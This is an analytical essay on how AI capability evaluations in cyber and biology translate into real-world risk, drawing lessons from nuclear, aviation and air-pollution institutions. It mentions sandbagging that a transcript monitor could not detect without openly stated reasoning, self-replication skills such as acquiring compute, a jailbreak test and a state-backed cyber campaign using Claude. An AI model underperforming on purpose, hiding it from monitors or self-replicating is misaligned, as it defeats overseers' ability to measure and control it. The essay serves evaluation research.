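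Sharing information doesn't correct errors that push every test result in the same direction. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly because it recognises a test, could cause such an error. The AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts for models that reasoned openly about underperforming. It found none, though a few models noticed that they were in a test and acted differently. The monitor could not detect a model that underperformed deliberately without saying so in its written reasoning. If many models did this, adding more tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be too low.

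### A trend with only a few models

The precision of an estimated doubling time depends on the number of models as well as the number of attempts. Suppose four record-holding models come out four months apart, with time horizons of 10, 14, 40 and 56 minutes. The best-fitting line gives a doubling time of 4.5 months, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.6 to about 15 months. Running each model a thousand more times would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from how unevenly the models improved. Four more models over the same period, scattered around the line in the same way, would narrow it to between 3.6 and 5.8 months.

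AISI checked its trend by leaving out one model at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which is good evidence that no single model produced the result. But readers could easily mistake that range for a margin of error. In the example with four models, leaving out any one of them gives a doubling time between 4.0 and 4.7 months, although the data are compatible with anything from 2.6 to 15 months. AISI acknowledges that it had few models. The true margin of error is probably wider than 4.1 to 5.0 months, but this doesn't undermine the broader conclusion that the horizon doubles in months rather than years.

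AISI has not always used its more careful methods in its published work. Most of the Trends Report, which came out seven months after HiBayES, uses an ordinary standard error that treats every task as independent. For the time horizons, AISI resampled tasks and runs in a way that accounts for their nesting.

### Did the trends predict the next models?

Two months after AISI's February estimate, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than the trend implied. AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. It had described its original trend as neither a prediction nor a law, but anyone who had used it to plan cyber defences would have prepared too slowly.

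Anthropic had presented Mythos Preview as so dangerous that it started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence on whether the model deserved this reputation. The reviewers judged the jump in exploit development (turning a software flaw into a working attack) to be real, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. They could not tell how much better it was at finding flaws in practice. Reports of new flaws had risen sharply, but so had spending on the search, which would turn up more flaws even with the same tools.

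Whether GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview in cyber ability depended on the test. Epoch AI found Mythos Preview well ahead in exploit development, but it was responding to sceptics who had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. The two models also scored similarly on hacking challenges run by the AI Security Institute (AISI). The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. AISI had given Mythos Preview 73% in April, so its two published scores for that model were further apart than the scores of the two models. GPT-5.5 also solved 99% of the tasks one level down, so that part of the test could no longer show which model was better.

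Progress has so far been faster than expected, so the trends have been more reliable as a minimum than as a forecast. The AI Security Institute also made a useful prediction that didn't depend on any trend line. In its April account of Mythos Preview, it warned that test networks without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the most capable models.

### Cyber ranges before Zero Energy

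On the cyber ranges, the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. The average is useful because a count of full completions would not distinguish Opus 4.6 from a model that failed at the first step.

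The table follows the results through the rest of the year.

| Model | Range | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first copy tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer copy | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer copy | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
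| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Anthropic gave AISI a newer copy of Mythos Preview within weeks of the first test. The newer copy had six completions out of ten, against three for the first, a difference that could easily be luck. But it also finished Cooling Tower, the industrial equipment range that the first copy had failed to complete. AISI concluded that updates to an existing model can change its estimate of what the best models can do. A trend line that includes each model only once, at its original release date, would miss such a change.

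Both of these ranges had a planted route to the target and no defenders, so they revealed little about well-protected networks.

### Zero Energy and its setup error

AISI built the Zero Energy range to test whether models could discover an attack path by themselves in a network with no deliberate way in, according to the abstract of its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design.

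The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate systems of accounts and permissions, for the company's offices, its network managers and its researchers. The network's protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that looks for attacks on each machine. The model starts on a computer connected to the network but has no password. It has to recover a scrambled copy of the main administrator's password for the research systems, which would give it control of them.

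GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so its true success rate under these conditions is probably at least 74%. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, which could overstate its success rate if the runs that stopped early were going badly. The finished runs took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

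How the models succeeded is probably more informative than their success rate. According to Zorz, they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. A result achieved this way is more likely to carry over to other networks than one that relied on a familiar flaw.

But AISI had misconfigured the network's router, which let the models disguise their connections as traffic from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services and the servers that control accounts from their starting machine, without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. The test therefore shows what the models could do after getting past the outer defences, but not whether they could have got past them.

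Other conditions made the attack easier. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security staff or defensive AI responded to the intrusion. It had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because the feature worked badly in the simulation. That may matter because the goal of the test was to recover a password. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, which AISI notes is unusual for a company today.

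AISI could find out how much the router error mattered by fixing it and running the models again. A dozen runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would come to about $2,000 in model use, though AISI would still need access to a copy of the model without safeguards.

The jump from no successes to complete success may also overstate how much the model improved. A range that counts only full completions can go from apparently impossible to nearly solved after a moderate improvement at each step, because a long attack fails if any essential step fails. Suppose an attack has 20 essential steps and the model gets one try at each. It will complete the attack about 1% of the time if it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, and about 82% of the time if it succeeds at each step 99% of the time.

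Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on other tests, which use real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on tasks labelled easy, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any tasks in the top category, "Elite". On a separate set of complete attacks, the average rose from 27% to 59%. These gains are large, but they don't look like a change from no ability to complete mastery. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard tasks than on easy ones, so Irregular's labels may not match how difficult the tasks are for models.

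AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer", according to Constantin. Success rates on the range no longer separate the two newest models, but time and cost still do, since GPT-6.2 Astra needed less than half as much of each. AISI also lacks a good reference point between Zero Energy and The Last Ones, because every published result on Zero Energy is either complete failure or complete success.

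Outsiders can read AISI's technical report but can't run the models on Zero Energy. Irregular's results are the closest thing to a replication. They support the claim that OpenAI's models improved greatly within a few months, but they don't show that other companies' models did. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) mentions plans to test models from other developers.

### Chemistry and biology against expert scores

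The AI Security Institute (AISI) also compares models with people in chemistry and biology. It wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory technique and general knowledge. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. In 2022 the best models scored about 40% below these experts in biology, and by 2025 they scored about 60% above them.

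These figures are relative to the experts' scores. A score 60% above the experts' 38% is about 61% of the available marks, so the best model still missed more than a third of them. The same 61% would be only 27% above the expert score on the chemistry set. The difference between "60% better" in one subject and "27% better" in another may therefore reflect differences in the experts' scores more than differences in the models' scores.

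The best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts on questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment. In late 2024, models also began to write workable laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Language models graded the protocols out of ten, and a score below five meant that an essential component was missing. AISI checked the grades by having some of the protocols tried in a real laboratory, which makes this result more convincing than the question scores.

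The weakest inference is from answering questions well to being able to do the work. Models that beat experts on the questions still could not reliably design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish. They could find the pieces online but sometimes joined them in the wrong order. Uplift studies are needed to determine whether models with good scores really help novices. Outsiders can't reproduce the trend because the questions and the models' names are secret, but anyone could build a similar set of questions and test current models on it.

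The same report contains trends in the skills a model would need to act without human control. On 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication, the best model's average success rate was below 5% in early 2023, and two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. A model would need all of these skills in sequence to replicate in the real world, so an average of 60% may correspond to a very small chance of completing the whole sequence.

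### The 40-fold difference in safeguards

The best-known safeguards figure in the Trends Report rests on much less evidence. The AI Security Institute tested two models for jailbreaks that work across many kinds of biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find one for the older model and more than seven hours for the newer one.

In the first test the expert found and used a weakness that was already public, while in the second the expert had to invent a new attack. If nobody had published the earlier weakness, the first test might have taken hours too, and the ratio could have been 2 or 3 instead of 40. The ratio compares two models on one type of misuse, and it depends heavily on what attackers already knew. It is good evidence that at least one company's model was much harder to break than another model had been, but poor evidence of how fast safeguards are improving in general.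 AISI reports that progress has been uneven between companies and types of request.

A less famous result from the same chapter is more general. AISI and the company Gray Swan took data from a public competition to attack AI agents and compared models' scores on a science benchmark with how well they resisted attacks. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI concluded that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them. This finding covers many models and attackers, comes with a separate paper, and gives officials a reason not to assume that a more capable model will be safer. However, the data are observational, and a different benchmark or set of attacks might show a stronger relationship.

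### How far open-weight models lag behind

Officials also want to know how long they have before anyone can download a model as capable as today's best closed ones. To estimate this, testers find the closed model that an open-weight model matches and count the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a post from July 2026, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

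AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February, so it was four months behind. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 separately that July and also found it four months behind in cyber capability. Two governments rarely publish the same general finding about the same model. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

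The lags were longer on The Last Ones, a cyber range. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models even when it was released. DeepSeek's lag here was therefore more than seven months, longer than AISI's headline estimate. AISI treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it struggles with long tasks of any kind.

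The claim that the gap between open and closed models is narrowing rests on two recent open models and on internal tests from 2025. Testers can also measure the lag only for closed models that an open model has matched. When AISI published the estimate, no open model it had tested had matched Mythos Preview, which was three months old. The lag behind that model could be much longer than seven months, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump.

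On the other hand, equal token budgets may make open models look further behind than they are for an attacker with limited money. On tasks that both models always solved, the closed model, Opus 4.5, cost $12.50 per task at list prices, and the open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, cost $0.28. An attacker could buy about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. A comparison at equal cost might show a shorter lag. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

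Outsiders can check this finding more easily than most of AISI's others, because the models are named, anyone can keep a copy of the open ones, and the method works with any benchmark. The tasks are private, but outsiders can replace them with public ones. In its Trends Report, AISI used other organisations' data to make a similar estimate for general ability. Open models lagged by four months on an index of mostly short tests and by eight months on METR's time horizons. AISI's own cyber tests and the outside data both suggest that open models lag further behind on long tasks. This pattern is probably a more durable finding than any specific estimate of the lag.

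### From test results to an international summary

Many officials learn about general findings through the International AI Safety Report, a summary of research on AI risk chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. UK AISI says it coordinated the interim edition in May 2024. The institute can therefore produce evidence and also organise the report that summarises it, so an AISI figure that appears in such a summary does not have a second source.

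foxphilip's blog post *5 Takes on Mythos* describes the report's 2025 edition as treating AI cyberattacks largely as a hypothetical risk, and the 2026 edition as discussing real incidents, including state-level attackers who used AI for partly autonomous operations. An actual attack on a company shows, for at least one case, how a model's abilities translate against defended systems in the real world. Time horizons and ranges can't show this, and AISI acknowledges that its trends don't. But investigators learn only about attacks that somebody detected, and they seldom know how many others failed, so incidents can't provide a success rate as tests do.

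## Checking test results against real-world harm

Test results show what a model can do. To estimate how much harm it is likely to cause, an analyst also needs facts that no model test includes, mostly about people and institutions.

### The links between a capability and a harm

Five things connect the two. Somebody has to want to cause harm (the actor). That person needs a model that will help, because its safeguards are weak or absent (access). With the model's help, they need to be able to do the work (skill). They then have to get past whatever might stop them, such as the police or a network's security staff (defences). What remains is how much harm a successful attempt does (damage). As a rough formula:

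expected harm per year = people who would try × share with access × share with enough skill × share who get past the defences × damage per success

Capability tests help estimate the skill term, and safeguard tests help estimate the access term. Testers don't observe the other terms, which belong in the third column of Cronbach's scheme. Because the terms multiply, a model that doubles the share of people with enough skill doubles the expected harm if nothing else changes. That could mean going from one attack in a thousand years to one in five hundred, or from ten attacks a year to twenty. The terms can also affect each other, since some people may try only once they think they could succeed.

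*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) fills in such a chain for one narrow scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. The model has six parameters: the number of people of each type, the share who could make a virus, the share who would be caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the share of attacks that would spread into an epidemic, and the number of people who would then die.

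Righetti then supposed that AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped with planning an attack. The estimated chance of such an epidemic rose from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work and estimated a smaller rise, from 0.1% to 0.6%.

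The uncertainty in Righetti's estimates is larger than the estimated effect of AI. The 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI capabilities and 0.15% to 13% with them. Most of the inputs are judgements, because such attacks have been very rare. A test could directly supply only the skill figure, and Righetti defines that threshold as the result of a randomised trial. Researchers have since run a trial close to the one Righetti describes.

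### Two biology results that seem to disagree

The AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate rises by a smaller factor than the odds. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 54% of the model users would have.

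In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) found that novices with access to AI models were no more likely to complete a set of core laboratory tasks. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants worked alone for eight weeks, using harmless materials, on tasks that stand in for parts of the work of making a virus. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

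A third experiment helps explain the difference. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems that required only a computer, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest.

| | AI Security Institute | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A written protocol judged feasible | Correct answers to problems on a computer | Three completed laboratory tasks |
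| Participants | Non-experts, number not given with the result | 57 novices | 153 novices |
| Models | Frontier models, not named | Several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | Frontier models of summer 2025, including the same three |
| Result with models, compared with the internet alone | 4.7 times the odds of success (2.8 to 7.9) | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) | 0.79 times the success rate (0.24 to 2.62) |

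Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit and Hong and colleagues didn't. The kind of task is a more likely reason than better models, because the two studies used many of the same models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also concludes that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

Low statistical power explains some of the rest. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A similar calculation gives it roughly a 90% chance of detecting a 4.7-fold increase. The trial would probably have shown AISI's written advantage if all of it had carried over to the laboratory,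 but it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

The trial's other measurements suggest that models helped participants. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The researchers did the pooled analysis after they knew the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's summary, claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect".

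This is a reasonable reading, and it bears on Righetti's threshold. The difference in completion rates is compatible with models enabling at most about 7% more of the participants to finish, which is below the 10% in the scenario. But the comparison is loose, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work, and most participants were still undergraduates. Righetti also co-authored the trial, so the two works are not independent.

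Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend deciding in advance how large an effect would be worrying and then testing whether the data rule it out. Their example is a fivefold improvement, which the trial rules out for its core tasks. They also want uplift studies to have at least 95% power, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. Few studies come near that level of power. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory studies with eight and ten participants.

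### Why the laboratory result may not last

In November 2026 a team from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) looked at one task in which participants had to make a choice at the computer before starting the hands-on work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them succeeded at the task, so the hands-on work seemed to be the main obstacle.

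According to the notebooks, many of the 56 people had ordered both the right materials and wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% instead of 21%. The models had often given bad advice. The team found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written prompts better.

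The 41% may be too high for novices in general, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But the reanalysis weakens the view that a lack of hands-on skill will keep novices from succeeding however good the models become. It was possible only because Hong and colleagues had kept detailed records beyond the two percentages in their headline result.

The AI Security Institute says that in its own internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rate or comparison group, and more motivated participants may both use a model more and work harder. Hong and colleagues could check the link between use and success in only one task, and heavier users did no better in it.

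Across the three studies, models from mid-2025 greatly improved what novices could write and work out on a computer, but improved what they could do in a laboratory much less, possibly not at all. None of the studies tested laboratory work by trained biologists, who need less help and can more easily spot bad advice. The 2025 laboratory result is not enough to reassure the public about a model released in late 2026 unless at least part of the trial is repeated with that model.

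### What forecasters made of the trial

While the trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict its result and say how different results would change their view of the danger. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 27% of the model group to finish the core tasks. Virologists, who knew the work best, expected 40% and were the least accurate.

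The forecasters also estimated the chance that in 2028 people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%. After learning the trial's result, those who answered a second survey lowered it to 0.2%. They then considered a hypothetical repeat with newer models in which 25% of the model group and 5% of the other group succeeded, and their median rose only to 0.7%.

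The forecasters expected risk to rise by much less than skill. This makes sense, because an attacker also needs a motive and has to avoid being caught, and because their definition included laboratory accidents that have nothing to do with AI. The figures are still opinions, and the middle half of the forecasts in the first survey ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The predictions may be the most useful part of the survey, since repeating the trial can check some of them. For example, forecasters predicted that 7% of the model group would succeed in 2026, which looks low if Rodriguez and colleagues are right about newer models.

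### Cyber tests, real systems and real attacks

In cyber, a model can do much of the work itself, so a user's lack of manual skill isn't a barrier. That makes it easier to go from a test to a real attack, but uplift studies also become outdated faster.

AISI commissioned RAND to find out how much models help less skilled attackers. For *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) asked 157 participants to attempt three complete attacks and gave half of the participants access to models. Most of the benefits were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical training. Models helped novices most at the beginning, which suggests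 that they mainly helped people get started.

The trial ended in January 2026 and used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. By the time RAND published the results in May, Mythos Preview had completed AISI's 32-step range alone. The models also refused requests from half of the participants who had AI. In contrast, AISI switches off safeguards for its hardest range tests, and Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers. The RAND trial is therefore better evidence of what an ordinary user could do with the models on sale in 2025 than of what a later model could do without safeguards.

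Scores from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, probably overstate what a model could do in a real attack, because nobody defends the ranges. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government post from June 2026, warns that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use. It also describes work to try frontier models in the government's own cyber defence.

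The AI Security Institute has also had several models attack its own staging environment, a copy of its live systems for trying out changes, with the same detection software and defences. Every model found weaknesses worth fixing, and some attacks combined several techniques, as attacks on the ranges do. This is good evidence that the models' skills carry over to software that a competent organisation maintains, but weaker evidence about criminals, who don't start with the owner's permission and help.

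Evidence from real attacks is scarcer. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work of attacking about 30 organisations, and had broken into a small number of them. This case is unusually informative because it includes a rough number of attempts as well as successes. In AISI's July 2026 incident, a human code reviewer rejected the malicious change. An ordinary check therefore worked against a model that was good at hacking, but one case can't show how often such checks work.

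Officials have to act on this evidence anyway. After the two GPT-6 models beat the Zero Energy range, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin. That advice is sensible even if the range greatly overstates the danger, because better security also helps against human attackers. Officials need a better estimate of how range results translate into successful attacks before they take expensive or restrictive measures, such as blocking a model's release. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to malicious cyber activity.

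### How nuclear regulators checked a risk model against events

Nuclear engineers had a similar problem in the 1970s. They needed the probability of an accident that had hardly ever happened, and they had data mainly on the parts of a plant. The Reactor Safety Study, which a team under Norman Rasmussen completed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, divided a meltdown into steps. Analysts started with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and listed the safety systems that should respond. They then multiplied the frequency of the fault by the probability that each system would fail. Their median estimate was one meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation.

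In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group also recommended using the method to analyse real events at plants. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

The commission started the Accident Sequence Precursor programme that year. Plant operators have to report significant faults, and the programme's analysts look for events that went part of the way to a meltdown and estimate how likely the remaining defences were to fail. For example, a plant might lose its outside power and then have one of its two emergency generators fail to start. If the other generator fails one time in 50, and the last backup pump fails one time in 20, the event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of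 damaging the core. Analysts can add up these probabilities across all events and divide by the number of reactor-years to get an accident rate without waiting for many accidents.

For its first report, in 1982, the programme screened about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors. It estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, 34 to 90 times the rate in the Reactor Safety Study. A few events, above all Three Mile Island, accounted for most of this estimate.

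The industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, replied that the new estimate was far too high. The points in dispute included how much credit to give operators for recovering from a fault, and whether old events still counted after plants had fixed the causes. Adding up the probabilities can also count the same danger twice, first as a near miss and again when the accident happens.

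Later experience suggests that neither figure was right for every period. At the Reactor Safety Study's rate, the chance of a core melt in the 430 or so reactor-years up to 1979 was about 2%, yet one happened. At the precursor programme's lowest rate, we would expect about seven more cases of core damage in the more than 4,000 American reactor-years since then, but there have been none. Part of the reason is probably that plants improved their equipment and training after Three Mile Island. When people act on the findings of a good reporting system, its earlier estimates go out of date.

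Analysts of AI risk could score near misses in the same way. If a model-driven attack got into a company's network and stole a password before staff noticed, and staff miss one such intrusion in five, the event would count as a fifth of a serious breach. The method would be less reliable for AI than for reactors, because companies' defences vary much more than plants' do, and because attackers look for the weakest defences, whereas equipment failures at a reactor aren't deliberate.

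### Confidential reports in aviation

Companies and security teams may not want to report near misses. Aviation had this problem too. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake and reported it to their own company, which had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

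The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, took over the reports. Under its Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong. Experienced aviation staff read the report and may telephone the reporter for details. They remove the identifying information, return the name slip to the reporter, and put the account in a public database. The FAA generally can't use the reports to punish people, unless they concern accidents or crimes, and it waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot reported them within ten days.

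NASA has received more than two million aviation safety reports and says that it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Researchers can still search the accounts by type of aircraft, phase of flight and kind of error. The database is most useful for showing that a problem exists. It can't provide accident rates, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported.

AI incident reporting could adopt only part of aviation's practice of removing names. Readers can learn a lot from a report of a confusing instruction without knowing the airline, but an AI incident report is much less informative without the model version. Because only a few companies make the leading models, the version also identifies the company. A reporting scheme could hide the victim and the reporter and still publish the model version. If developers refused to take part on those terms, the scheme could replace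 each version with a permanent code and let approved researchers see which version it refers to.

### What AI incident reports need, and which ones the law requires

An incident report can improve a risk estimate only if an analyst can connect it to the earlier tests. It should give the exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and the register number or title of each relevant evaluation. It should also state what the attacker could probably have done without AI, which steps the model carried out, which defence stopped the attack or failed to, and how much harm resulted. Foiled attempts matter as much as successful ones because they are precursors to successful attacks.

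Analysts would also need to know how much people use each model. Suppose one model finishes a cyber range in most attempts and another never does. If reports show twice as many attacks using the first model, but people use it for ten times as many cyber tasks, the range score may be a poor guide to misuse. Developers have usage figures for the models they host, but nobody has them for open-weight models running on private computers. Victims also often can't tell which model an attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all. Reports will therefore undercount the misuse of open models.

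The reporting duties in force in 2026 cover only part of this. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Developers who follow the voluntary code that accompanies the law report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and include the model involved and the chain of events. California's law on frontier AI, in effect since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A similar New York law, with a 72-hour limit, takes effect in January 2027.

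These laws define an incident mostly by the harm it has done. California's also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a greatly increased risk of catastrophe, which is closer to a precursor of harm. But an attack that a company's security staff stopped would usually not qualify, so officials would not receive reports of most near misses. California requires a report to include only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. A report could meet these requirements without naming the model version or mentioning any earlier tests.

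Both laws place reporting duties on developers, not on testers or victims. The AI Security Institute chose to publish its account of the July 2026 incident. A private tester whose agents had done the same thing without causing serious harm would probably not have had to disclose it under either law.

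## Choosing the institution that runs tests and keeps the results

How much outsiders learn from a testing body depends heavily on who funds it, who chooses its questions, who can compel access to the models it tests, who must publish, and who keeps the data. A body can do well on one of these and badly on the rest. For example, a regulator with a legal right to test every model could still keep all its results secret, and developers may soon stop giving models to an institute that publishes everything.

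Air pollution research and chemical safety testing have each had a partial solution for more than 40 years.

### The Health Effects Institute

In the 1970s, American carmakers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) didn't trust each other's research on exhaust fumes. In 1980 they set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit in Massachusetts, to produce studies that both would accept. The EPA and the carmakers have traditionally split its funding about equally. The companies had a reason to contribute because Congress had required them in 1977 to show that new emission controls did not create unreasonable health risks.

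Sponsors can comment on HEI's research plans, but a committee of scientists chooses the studies. A separate committee, which has no part in choosing or supervising them, reviews each final report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. HEI publishes the report and the commentary together, whatever the study found. It does not recommend regulations, and its board has no ties to the sponsors. (The first chairman was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor.)

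HEI's best-known work began with a dispute over two outside studies. Harvard's Six Cities study, published in 1993, followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, the researchers found that death rates were 26% higher in Steubenville, Ohio, the most polluted city, than in Portage, Wisconsin, the least polluted. In 1995 a larger study using American Cancer Society records found death rates 17% higher in the areas with the most fine-particle pollution than in those with the least.

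The EPA relied heavily on both studies when it set its first limit on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but the researchers refused because they had promised participants confidentiality. Without the data, critics couldn't check the results and the EPA couldn't prove the critics wrong.

Harvard and the Cancer Society asked HEI to arrange an outside check. HEI appointed an expert panel, which chose a team led by Daniel Krewski, a statistician at the University of Ottawa. The original researchers gave the team their confidential data. Krewski's team compared samples of the electronic records with the original questionnaires and death certificates, then tried to reproduce the published results. It found a programming error that had removed about 1% of the follow-up time in the Six Cities study. The corrected estimates were 28% for Six Cities,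 up from 26%, and 18% for the Cancer Society study, up from 17%.

The team then tried different statistical models and accounted for about 20 characteristics of the cities, such as income, climate and health services. The link between pollution and death held up under most of these changes. It was stronger among people with less education. It weakened when the team also accounted for sulphur dioxide, so fine particles may not have been the only cause. The check therefore confirmed the original results and added new knowledge.

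HEI published the reanalysis in July 2000, three years after the EPA had set its limit. That is far too slow for a decision about releasing an AI model, but not for checking a claim that many later decisions depend on. AISI's estimate that cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months is a good candidate for such a reanalysis. An independent panel could choose a team, and AISI could show the team the private tasks, transcripts and timings. The team could then publish its conclusions without releasing any of that material.

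A reanalysis like this won't satisfy everyone. Some politicians kept calling the air pollution studies "secret science", and in January 2021 the EPA adopted a rule that gave less weight to studies whose data the public couldn't obtain. A court struck down the rule within a month. People who distrust the EPA may also distrust an institute that gets half its money from the EPA.

HEI also can't compel anyone to cooperate. The reanalysis went ahead because Harvard and the Cancer Society wanted it. This weakness would matter more for AI, because only the developer can supply an unreleased model, whereas anyone can measure the air in Steubenville.

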